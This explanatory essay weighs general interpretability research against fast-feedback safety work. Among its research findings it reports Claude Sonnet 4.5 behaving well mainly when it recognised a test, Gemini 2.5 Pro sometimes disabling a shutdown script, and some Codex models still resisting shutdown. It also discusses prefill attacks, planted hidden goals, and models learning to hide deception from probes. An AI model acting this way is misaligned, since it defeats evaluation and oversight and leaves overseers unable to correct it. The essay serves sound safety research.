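# Choosing a research direction in AI safety: general interpretability or fast-feedback work on current systems

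## The two research directions and the terms needed to compare them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, error, or the pursuit of aims their developers never intended. A researcher, or a foundation that funds the work, typically has a few years of effort to allocate. The systems that matter most do not exist yet, so everyone experiments on substitutes, either small networks built for study or current commercial models. Some researchers build general methods for understanding neural networks, hoping the methods will still work on later systems. Others take a problem in a current model, try something, and find out within days or weeks whether it helped.

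General interpretability research aims to develop methods that explain how neural networks compute and that apply to many models, including future ones. Its advocates call the fullest version "ambitious interpretability". *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) describes its goal as a full understanding of how neural networks work. Gao's example is a project on circuit sparsity at OpenAI. The researchers train small language models from scratch, forcing most of the internal connections to zero, and then trace how the remaining connections carry out a simple task. They can often understand one such mechanism completely in a day. Gao accepts that the approach cannot scale to the largest models, but hopes that a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would teach researchers how to build the next larger one.

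Fast-feedback work is research on a specific current model or problem in which an experiment shows within days or weeks whether an idea works. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe an example from Anthropic in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing that it was in a test, and it behaved well when it noticed. A team led by Jack Lindsey altered the model's internal activity to weaken this awareness, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The team did this without a full account of how Sonnet detects a test. The alteration might have pushed the model towards bad behaviour directly. Nanda and colleagues think this unlikely in this case but say that anyone using the technique has to check for it.

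Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their version of fast-feedback work "pragmatic interpretability". It draws on interpretability skills, and researchers judge it by results on tasks. The team organises it around proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models, chosen because success on them should indicate progress on a problem expected in future models. For example, suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 is a proxy for doing the same in a far more capable successor. When no current model has the flaw researchers want to study, they can train one that does, which they call a model organism. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other teams tried to find it. Proxies can mislead, because a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" will do well on a poorly designed test but miss strategic deception. A good score also means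 little unless researchers compare it with the score of a baseline, the simplest method that could do the job.

### Activations, features and circuits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, which a stack of layers revises until the model can predict the next token. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed, and they determine how each layer revises the list. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information held at a single token. Because the contributions add up, researchers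 can split the total and examine what each component contributed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason transformers suit mechanistic analysis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Researchers have moved from studying single neurons to studying features, which are concepts or properties that a network represents internally, wherever in its activations they sit. A neuron is one number in a layer's activations. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many others respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so labelling them explains little. Barez and colleagues count a candidate as a feature only if its strength predicts that the concept is present and changing it changes the behaviour connected with the concept. Many known features are directions, which are fixed patterns across many numbers that can be present more or less strongly.

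Superposition is the leading explanation for why single neurons respond to several concepts. It is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. A network that tolerates a little interference between features can use those extra directions, and each neuron then helps represent many features. The hypothesis remains unproved for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

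If superposition is right, a researcher needs a tool that pulls the overlapping features apart. The best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over activations collected from a large body of text:

L = ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h)

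Here *h* is the list of activations at one place in the model. The encoder *E* turns it into *z*, a much longer list with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder *D* reconstructs the activations by multiplying each feature's direction by its entry in *z* and adding up the results. The term ‖h − D(z)‖² is the squared distance between the original activations and this reconstruction. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of the entries in *z*, so it is small when few features are active. The number λ sets how much weight the second term gets relative to the first. Raising it reduces the number of active features but makes the reconstruction less accurate. If *h* has 4,000 numbers and the dictionary has sixteen times as many features, *z* has 64,000 entries, nearly all of them zero for any given token.

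Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but the count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The formula therefore uses the sum of the sizes of the entries in *z*. Training could lower this sum without reducing the number of active features, by shrinking every entry in *z* and lengthening the feature directions to compensate, so researchers usually fix those directions at length one. The formula doesn't measure whether people can understand the features, so researchers can only hope that they will and check afterwards.

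Features describe what a network represents, and a circuit is a set of connected network parts that use those representations to produce a behaviour. In a well-known example from 2022, a small language model correctly completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit researchers found for this behaviour contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. Gao reports that in the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of similar complexity. As Gao acknowledges, the comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because those models were built to be readable and the 2022 model was not. To check a circuit, the researchers replace everything outside it with average values and see whether the behaviour still occurs.

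*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the description. An SAE helps with decomposition but leaves most of the other two steps to be done.

### Probes, steering and written reasoning

Much useful work, such as training probes, does not require decomposition. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher can collect activations from honest and dishonest answers, label them, and train a probe to tell them apart. Probes take little effort to build and little compute to run. They show that information about the property is available in the activations, but a further experiment is needed to show whether the model uses it.

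One such experiment is steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. To find a direction, a researcher can run the model on two prompts that differ in the property of interest and take the difference between the activations. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the best method was a direction taken from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite all the research on them. Steering can also test a claim about mechanism. Researchers who believed that one direction governs a model's refusals predicted that removing it would make the model answer harmful requests, and it did. But Barez and colleagues point out that a direction can control refusal without being all of how the model represents it.

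Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares it to working memory. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row for one token. A longer sequence of steps has to pass through the written text, where a person or another model can read it. (Designs with recurrent depth, which run the same layers several times per token, loosen this limit.)

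White-box methods, such as probes, steering, SAEs and circuits, use a model's internal activations or weights. Black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs, including the chain of thought. Either kind of method can be used to understand a model or for other aims, and Nanda and colleagues divide the work into four categories. They call white-box work aimed at understanding "mechanistic interpretability" and white-box work with other aims, such as the steering of Sonnet 4.5, "model internals". Black-box work aimed at understanding, such as reading a chain of thought to find out why a model acted, is black-box interpretability, and black-box work with other aims is standard machine learning.

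### Speed and generality are separate

The time it takes to learn whether an idea works is separate from the range of models or problems to which the result might apply. Both general and specific research include fast and slow projects, though it is easy to assume that general research is slow and specific research is fast.

| | Meant for many models or problems | Tied to one model or behaviour |
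|---|---|---|
| **Answer in days or weeks** | Steering with a direction taken from one pair of prompts; a ready-made "lens" for reading activations | Finding out why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script |
| **Answer in months or years** | Circuit sparsity; SAEs as a universal way to read activations | Working out the full circuit behind one small behaviour of one model |

A researcher can quickly try the steering recipe on any model whose activations are open to inspection, although each model needs its own direction. The lens in the same cell is a similar tool. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which applies one linear map at each layer to turn activations into a list of the concepts the model represents there. They have released code and finished lenses, and they ask readers to treat the result as they would a colleague's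 preliminary experiments at a lab meeting.

The Gemini investigation was quick and narrow. DeepMind's researchers gave the model a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down once it asked for the next one. Gemini could prevent the shutdown by disabling a script, and sometimes it did. The team read its chain of thought and saw that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence, Gemini always complied. They did not need to examine the model's internals. The finding concerns one model in one artificial setting, and some of OpenAI's Codex models later still resisted occasionally when given the same clarified instruction.

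The two sides disagree about the lower left cell, specifically about what counts as feedback. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made measurable progress by reducing reconstruction error for a given number of active features. But they could not say how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. They report learning little in the first six months after SAEs became prominent about whether the method could produce a readable version of any activation. Gao replies that researchers can measure progress on ambitious work well enough. The strictest tests of an explanation give every existing technique a score of zero, so researchers start with weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve. Both sides accept that general work can produce numbers quickly. Gao counts a better score on a test of understanding as progress in itself, whereas Nanda and colleagues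 want to see the understanding help with some task outside interpretability.

Projects also move between cells. A group supervised by Lindsey spent a month or two, without a firm goal, on the open question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They found a direction that seemed to track it, which gave them claims they could test quickly, such as that holding the direction at a high value makes a model harder to manipulate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) moved from a general method to a specific use in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They trained it on three Claude models, then used it in the pre-release audit of one of them, Claude Opus 4.6. It revealed cases in which the model's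 activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

### What can carry over to later systems

Transfer is how well a finding, method or skill carries over to a different model, training method or architecture. The three stay useful for different lengths of time, and the Sonnet 4.5 audit produced all of them. The 8% figure is a finding about one model, and it loses most of its use when that model is retired. The recipe for finding and subtracting a direction is a method, which another team can try on the next model. The team also gained skill in investigating a model under deadline and ruling out other explanations.

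Nanda and colleagues think that facts learned from models very different from future systems are rarely useful directly. One of their examples is a project that used SAEs to study why models produce made-up answers. It found features that respond to whether the model has any information about the person or thing named. They valued this result mainly as evidence that SAEs are good at revealing things nobody was looking for. They are much more optimistic about the skills of interpretability researchers, which they say have transferred well to other safety problems. This is the team's judgement of its own abilities, and nobody has measured how well those skills transfer.

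Findings about one architecture sometimes help improve another. Interpretability researchers working on transformers discovered induction heads, pairs of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, that discovery led to better state space models, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text in place of attention. Induction heads perform a computation language models need, so a finding about them was more likely to be useful elsewhere than a finding about where one model stores one concept. It therefore helps to ask what lasting product a project is meant to have. Studying a single model's quirk can be reasonable if it tests a method, and a general theory can be a poor choice if it fits only the small networks on which it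 was developed.

### How the field reached this point

Researchers were studying what neural networks represent long before chatbots, and they used probes widely from about 2016. The circuits programme began in 2020 with a series of articles on image-recognition networks in the online journal *Distill*. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* followed with work on language models, including a mathematical framework for transformers in December 2021 and a study of small models built to display superposition in September 2022. In May 2023 Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) set out the general programme, which was to resolve superposition first and then study large models. Dictionary learning, the family of techniques that includes SAEs, seemed to offer a way to resolve superposition. Anthropic used it to extract readable features from a one-layer transformer in October 2023 and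 from Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and in March 2025 it published a method for tracing the steps behind a model's response to a single prompt. The disagreement became public on 1 December 2025, when the DeepMind team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal, citing slow progress. Gao published a defence of that goal four days later. A year afterwards, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, long the main group pursuing the general programme, had also shifted substantially towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

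## The arguments for each direction and the replies

Two posts made the disagreement public in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues say that complete reverse engineering should continue as one bet among several. Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, doesn't ask anyone to stop working on current models. But they disagree about which direction the next researcher should choose, and the answer depends on how research makes progress and what future AI will be like.

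### The case for fast feedback

Nanda and colleagues want to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, goes well. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers easily fool themselves unless they test their work on objective tasks.
2. Long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps, and research with feedback on each step moves faster for the same effort.
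3. The work should pay off within about ten years.
4. The first truly dangerous systems will probably look similar to today's language models, so tasks on today's models are reasonable stand-ins.
5. Therefore the next interpretability researcher will probably do more good by working on safety-relevant tasks in current models than by trying to reverse-engineer networks completely.

The team begins with what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would leave the world better prepared for AGI, and then looks for a proxy task that tracks it. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved towards the North Star. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda says the team wants both because an objective task helps to show that an insight is true, while the North Star is meant to guard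 against the many true insights that are useless.

One project the team supervised followed this sequence. Training data sometimes contains misleading cues that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that let a capable model recognize it is in training. The North Star was to control what a model learns from such data. For the proxy task, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang took data in which every example contained an unwanted cue and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing, during training, the parts of the model's activations that corresponded to the unwanted concepts.

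Other projects start from curiosity, and the team limits the time spent on them. Researchers pick a setting that resembles future systems in some important way and explore it freely, stopping every few days to ask what they have found. After two weeks they look for a task that would confirm the finding. If they can't find one, they may extend the time once, and then they should move on. The team considers two weeks an aggressive target and accepts that some work, such as developing new architectures, needs longer.

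Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin worked this way when they compared a reasoning model, trained to think at length before it answers, with the base model it was made from. The two models' predictions differed sharply at only a few tokens, often at the start of sentences beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to go over its own work. The base model could also backtrack fairly well if the researchers supplied the "Wait". They guessed that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to backtrack. To check, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nanda and colleagues don't mind that nobody had set this task in advance, but they do ask that the check not rest purely on interpretability's own concepts. Finding an SAE feature that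 looks like test awareness on inspection is weak evidence compared with showing that steering with a direction changes what the model does.

The team also tells researchers to try the simplest method first. For most problems, that means a few days of prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought. Another simple method is the prefill attack, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The team says researchers should design a new method only when these fail, and the new method then has to outperform them. What counts as simple depends on the tools a team already has.

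Hardly anyone disputes that researchers fool themselves. Nanda and colleagues' main evidence for this is their own year of work on SAEs, and Gao agrees that a field needs good empirical feedback. People disagree more about when a researcher needs an objective task. Lindsey, whose group at Anthropic they admire, finds such tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. Nanda and colleagues attribute the group's success to unusually good research taste and early access to new models, where almost any exploration turns up something, and they doubt that most readers have either. An earlier dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, set a looser condition, under which research needed either an empirical grounding or a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful. Ambitious work could qualify with such an argument.

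Nanda and colleagues present the claim about shorter steps as a general belief about research and give no data for it. They concede that undirected science might produce rarer but larger successes, and say that members of their own team disagree about how much of it to do.

The ten-year horizon only partly separates the two sides. Nanda and colleagues would want tight feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, though they particularly value work that becomes useful within two to five years. A commenter on Gao's post who defends the ambitious programme calls a research agenda promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour.

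Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the field already has enough people doing curiosity-driven work. Nanda and colleagues believe it does, because this is the work most researchers find appealing. But they say it is hard to tell whether complete reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded.

### If AGI turns out to be fundamentally different

The riskiest premise behind fast-feedback work is that dangerous systems will resemble current ones. Nanda and colleagues reply that someone who expects AGI to be wildly different from language models should be less excited about their approach, but also about nearly all empirical safety work. They think that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably look roughly like current models. If the paradigm changes anyway, they argue, a team that tries hard to understand whatever is at the frontier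 can adapt. They grant that foundational science looks more attractive to someone who expects a big change, but say that it is hard to know what will transfer and that much interpretability research doesn't transfer well anyway. They suggest choosing topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition.

The advice about adapting could be right even if the forecast is wrong, but the team would then keep its skills while its earlier results may be of little use. Waiting for the frontier to arrive can also delay important work. Nanda and colleagues consider it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of written text, but they think it is hard to study productively now because nobody knows what those models will look like. If such models spread quickly, researchers will have to start late. Another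 commenter under the post would allow work without a proxy task only if the researcher can explain both why a task is hard to find and why the work is still worth doing.

A related exchange in the comments was about which models are the best substitutes for future systems. Nanda and colleagues prefer to explore real models and are wary of toy models, tiny language models and specially built model organisms, whose quirks may not generalise. One commenter objected that current models are poor substitutes too, since future ones will be aware of their situation and possibly scheming. For example, the commenter said, prefill attacks might work today only because current models aren't looking out for them. The commenter proposed training a model to know about prefill attacks and then testing whether they still work. The reply on the post's behalf accepted this approach for testing one narrow, expected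 property, but not for open-ended exploration, and the commenter largely agreed. So a specially built model can be the better substitute when researchers know which future trait they are worried about.

### The case for general understanding

Gao starts from the opposite expectation about future systems. The argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* can be set out like this:

1. Outward behaviour often cannot separate the hypotheses that matter most, such as whether a model is scheming, and an understanding of its mechanisms can.
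2. AGI will probably look very different from current models, so knowledge that applies beyond current models is worth more.
3. People who know why an alignment method works are better placed to know when it will stop working.
4. Researchers can measure their progress towards full understanding.
5. Therefore full understanding is worth pursuing even though it may prove impossible, because the payoff would be so large.

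Gao supports the first point by comparing testing a model from the outside to debugging a program with print statements, which display a value or two each time the program runs. Each run gives a little information, and the programmer may build up a misleading picture. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect everything at that moment, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once, including some the programmer didn't know they had made.

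The analogy describes well what researchers would gain from a debugger for networks, but it doesn't show that one is possible. A programmer using a debugger already knows what most of the variables are for, because people wrote the program and named them, whereas nobody named the parts of a trained network. Nanda and colleagues also report that outward evidence explained more than they expected. For example, the chain of thought was enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown. They no longer think that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous. The shutdown case was easy in one respect, though, because the model wrote down its confusion. Gao's argument concerns models whose behaviour fits an innocent and a sinister explanation equally well, as a competent schemer's would.

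To support the claim about knowing why a method works, Gao gives the example of fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until it runs. Such a fix may fail without warning at the next change, whereas someone who understands the fault can tell which changes are safe. Gao adds that many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough. The reasoning is sound, but an explanation gives this protection only if it is correct and covers the parts that later change. Researchers who are too confident in a partial explanation may be worse off than those who know they are guessing.

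On measurement, Gao proposes two families of tests, one for features and one for circuits. To test an explanation of when a feature is active, researchers use the explanation alone to simulate the feature's activity, then put the simulated values into the model in place of the real ones. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. The strict test for an account of a circuit is called causal scrubbing. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that should make no difference if the account is correct, and check whether the behaviour survives. Gao admits that these tests have flaws and expects researchers to find more as they improve. A team that passes a harder test may also end up with a paper that looks no more impressive than its last one, so Gao wants the field to reward rigour more. Nanda and colleagues would still not be satisfied without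 results on tasks outside interpretability, though they would be delighted if a very complex method produced them.

The commenter on Gao's post who used the ten-year yardstick also makes an argument that Gao does not. Many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. If a probe detects deceptive reasoning and developers train the model until the probe no longer detects any, the model may have stopped deceiving, or it may have learned to represent deception in a form the probe misses. The commenter thinks this limits how well pragmatic methods can work. Developers can slow the problem, for instance by using the signal to choose between training methods without training on it directly, but they can't remove it. In the commenter's view, ambitious interpretability should be less limited, because people who can see what went wrong can fix the cause. Another commenter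 suggests that in the worst case a model could encrypt its thoughts. These are predictions about how training will change models, and experimenters can test at least some of them on current models.

### Whether anyone can fully understand a network

The sharpest reply to Gao came from a commenter who asked what "full understanding" would mean. If it means that one person could answer any question about the model, the commenter considers it unattainable, because AI systems absorb much of the world's vast detail and no person can hold it all in mind. The person could instead consider only the details that a given question requires, but to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which again requires all the detail. The remaining option is to settle for good but imperfect arguments. The commenter became less hopeful about these after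 researchers found self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when someone disables one part, so the experiment gives a false picture of what the disabled part did. The commenter suggests that anyone who settles for such arguments might as well call the work pragmatic.

The same commenter likes most of the ambitious projects and definitely wants them in the portfolio. These projects seem especially likely to let researchers do new things, and many are more likely to work on very different future systems. But the commenter objects to justifying them by a goal that nobody can reach.

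*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a more hopeful answer to the objection that complex systems can't be explained. It argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and the complexity of living things doesn't deter biologists. But Barez and colleagues point out that people specify how a network learns, not what it learns, which weakens the comparison. The advantage over biology is therefore mostly that researchers can read every number in a network and repeat any experiment exactly.

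Nanda and colleagues think a network contains some clear structure that explains the main qualitative features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability's successes have come from the clear structure, and researchers have made little progress on the tail. If that is right, the choice between the two directions depends partly on which of these would produce dangerous behaviour. A coherent, long-running plan to deceive would plausibly leave clear structure in the network, while a rare failure on an odd input might come entirely from the tail.

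### Breakthroughs and theories of change

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments to Nanda and colleagues' whole approach to choosing work. A theory of change is an account, written in advance, of how a project will lead to the result people want. Ngo suspects that thinking in terms of theories of change, comparative advantage and benefits within ten years steers people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. In a deliberately provocative version of the argument, he claimed that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change beforehand for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories.

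Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, made a similar case using the history of the telescope. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles, a useful trade that Bau compares to pragmatic interpretability. In 1609 Galileo built a telescope from Murano glass and showed the Venetian Senate ships that were still hours from port, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, doesn't reject practical work but wants researchers to keep asking what thinking is, now that, in Bau's view, AI provides a second example to study. A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he had long worked on the great questions of his time, and Bau agreed and changed the text.

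That correction brings the story closer to the DeepMind team's position, which leaves room for curiosity in a well-chosen setting. Such stories are still weak evidence, because Newton, Darwin and Galileo are famous for having succeeded, and few people tell stories about the curious people who found nothing. Comparing the two ways of working would require knowing how often each fails.

Ngo also complained more broadly that large parts of AI safety had become "marginalist" and no longer even tried to solve the problem of misaligned AI. He later clarified that he mainly had other work in mind, such as capability evaluations, scenario writing and policy, and that he considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than those. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, replied that many people believe incremental approaches can reduce risk substantially, and that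 he thinks the vast majority of progress in the world happens that way. He listed chain-of-thought monitoring, the interpretability of reasoning models and AI control, which means guarding against a model that may be working against its developers. He said any of these could be what prevents a catastrophe, though perhaps no one would know that beforehand.

Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" and separated three kinds of work. Some projects mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Others use engineering to make models better aligned. He wants more of the third kind, science, which he recognises by two signs: it could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it works, people will know so in advance. He sees ambitious interpretability as an attempt at science, and pragmatic interpretability as an attempt at engineering that may drift towards persuasion.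 For example, a project to stop models behaving differently when tested could help to fix them, or could end up mainly supplying evidence for a political argument. Shah noted that "engineering" in this sense covers a lot of what most people call science, including much academic work.

They eventually found that they disagreed about how likely safety work is to help. Ngo believes that a contribution is reliably positive only if its author is trying to do something principled. He counts only interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents) as clearly good, and is unsure whether most other safety work helps, harms or has no net effect. Shah accepts that any action might backfire, but still expects the engineering work as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

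Shah backed this with an argument about curves. In complicated situations, he thinks, the chance of success usually follows a logistic curve in the quality of everything people do about the problem:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *P* is the probability that things go well and *x* is the overall quality of the effort. The slope of the curve is P(1 − P). It is 0.25 when *P* is 50% and about 0.01 when *P* is 99%, so a small improvement raises *P* about 25 times as much in the first case. Ngo puts the chance of doom below 50% but doesn't expect incremental work to help reliably. Shah finds this combination odd, because anyone near the middle of the curve should expect many ordinary improvements to matter. He allows for exceptions if the world is already either nearly safe or nearly doomed, or if people can barely tell improvements from mistakes. Ngo's doubts about whether most safety work helps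 or harms come close to the second exception, so the curve alone doesn't refute him. To settle the disagreement, they would have to check whether people could tell at the time that particular past interventions were improvements.

Another commenter worried that curiosity could backfire too, since it arguably drove AI progress until commercial incentives took over. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field put that aim on hold with the rise of deep learning, in favour of scores that are easier to read. He acknowledged that such an explanation is easy to find after the fact.

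### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that proxy tasks are exposed to this by design. They tell researchers to look for flaws in their proxies regularly, by asking how progress on the task could fail to bring progress on the real goal, or North Star, and by testing on different data. If the proxy no longer tracks that goal, the team changes or drops it. Researchers can also build a future difficulty into the task. For example, to simulate a superhuman model whose outputs people can't judge, they can agree not to read a current model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model.

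*Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Amer, 2026) supports the pragmatic approach but calls this answer incomplete. Telling people to attack their proxies leaves open who should do it, when and how, and above all how anyone would notice that a proxy had silently stopped working. The North Star can't reveal such a failure, because it concerns future models that nobody can yet test. Barez and colleagues also list the fidelity of proxies as an open problem.

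Nanda and colleagues give an example of the weakness themselves. In the exercise where teams searched for a model's hidden goal, the dataset they received included a small share of obviously suspicious training documents. Some winning approaches were essentially elaborate searches for those documents. It is far from clear that this would work on a real model with a goal nobody had planted, although Nanda and colleagues still consider the exercise valuable. Careful readers found this flaw by looking at how teams had won, and could not have found it from the score alone.

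*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to state exactly what causal claim a result supports. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are correlation, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case. For example, a probe that predicts when a model will refuse harmful requests shows only a correlation. If changing the model's activations changes how often it refuses, researchers can conclude that the change has this effect under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new ways of tricking the model. Claiming that a certain change would have caused refusal on one particular prompt requires stronger evidence, and even that wouldn't extend to other prompts without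 a model of the underlying structure.

Joshi and colleagues present these tools as a complement to the pragmatic approach. A team that writes down the conditions it tested at least knows which changes in a later model would void its result. The same practice applies equally to ambitious work, where researchers often describe a circuit as *the* mechanism when they have only shown that removing it has an effect. Writing down the conditions can't show how future models will differ, so Amer's question remains partly open.

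In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh worries that relying on proxies will, over time, favor projects that improve a metric, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. Work that uses a model's internals is slow, and under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with faster black-box methods. Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. Its makers warn that the describing model may infer things the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description. Yogesh concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving the metric.

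Nanda and colleagues would answer that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher who claims to know why a model deceives can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception, or design an input that should fool the model, and then test whether it works. Such tasks reward insight, but only where someone can already think of a prediction to test, and Yogesh is concerned with insight that has no use yet.

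### What counts as a concrete task

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use data and models to make decisions, has a more technical complaint. Calls for concrete tasks will not settle which methods work, argues Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, until researchers define "concrete task". Her definition has five parts:

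- the possible states of the world, *s*
- the actions *a* that a person can take
- the signal *v*, which is everything the person sees before acting
- a scoring rule *u(a, s)*, which gives a score to each action in each state
- the true joint probability of signals and states

Suppose an auditor must decide whether a model's training data included toxic comments. The state is whether it did, and the action is to flag the model or not. The auditor scores 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The signal is a prompt, the model's continuation and a list of the most active SAE features with text descriptions. Changing the signal, the scoring or the share of toxic models would make this a different task, even if both were called "detect toxic training".

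With all five parts fixed, researchers can calculate the best score anyone could achieve. They imagine a perfect reasoner who knows the true probabilities, and compare its expected score with and without the signal:

value of the signal = E_v[ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ] − max_a E( u(a, s) )

The first term is the average score when the reasoner sees each signal and picks the best action for it. The second is the average score from the best single action when the reasoner knows only the overall probabilities. If half of all models have toxic training data, the second term is 0.5. If a perfect reasoner with the signal would be right 55% of the time, the signal is worth five percentage points. Researchers could hardly use that task to show that any tool was useful, so they would learn almost nothing about a tool from finding no benefit.

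Hullman concludes that an explanation computed from information the auditor already has can't raise the auditor's best possible performance, because a perfect reasoner would have extracted everything from that information anyway. This holds only if the auditor has all the information that went into the explanation. An auditor who sees only prompts and outputs may learn something new from a tool that reads activations, which is the main reason to build white-box tools. Researchers therefore need to decide what the auditor without the tool is allowed to see before they run a comparison.

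Because real auditors reason imperfectly, an explanation can help them even when it adds no information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, therefore separate three quantities: the most that any decision-maker could achieve with the explanation, how much of that possible gain people don't already achieve without it, and how much their decisions actually improve when they receive it. A tool with great potential can have no effect in practice if people misread it.

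Hullman also describes a common error in user studies, where researchers give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then grade them by another. A participant who is trying to avoid false alarms will flag few models and look incompetent to a researcher who counts only accuracy. Her criticism supports the pragmatic side's demand for tests, but it also casts doubt on any result whose task wasn't specified. She acknowledges that it doesn't tell researchers which task to choose. Her method can test both understanding and action, because researchers can ask the auditor for a probability as well as a decision. They can then tell whether the auditor failed to take in the information or took it in but used it badly.

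### Training an assistant to do the interpreting

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published two weeks after Gao's post, takes a position between the two. It credits pragmatic researchers with grounding their work in actual behaviour, and ambitious researchers with recognising that networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones, a structure that any efficient explanation must use. It argues that pragmatic work makes too little use of this structure, and that ambitious work is very indirect and may be impossible.

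The proposal is to train an AI assistant to interpret a model. Researchers choose a task, such as predicting the effect of altering an activation, that the assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about the model's internals. They train the assistant on a lot of data and design it so that people can access what it has learned.

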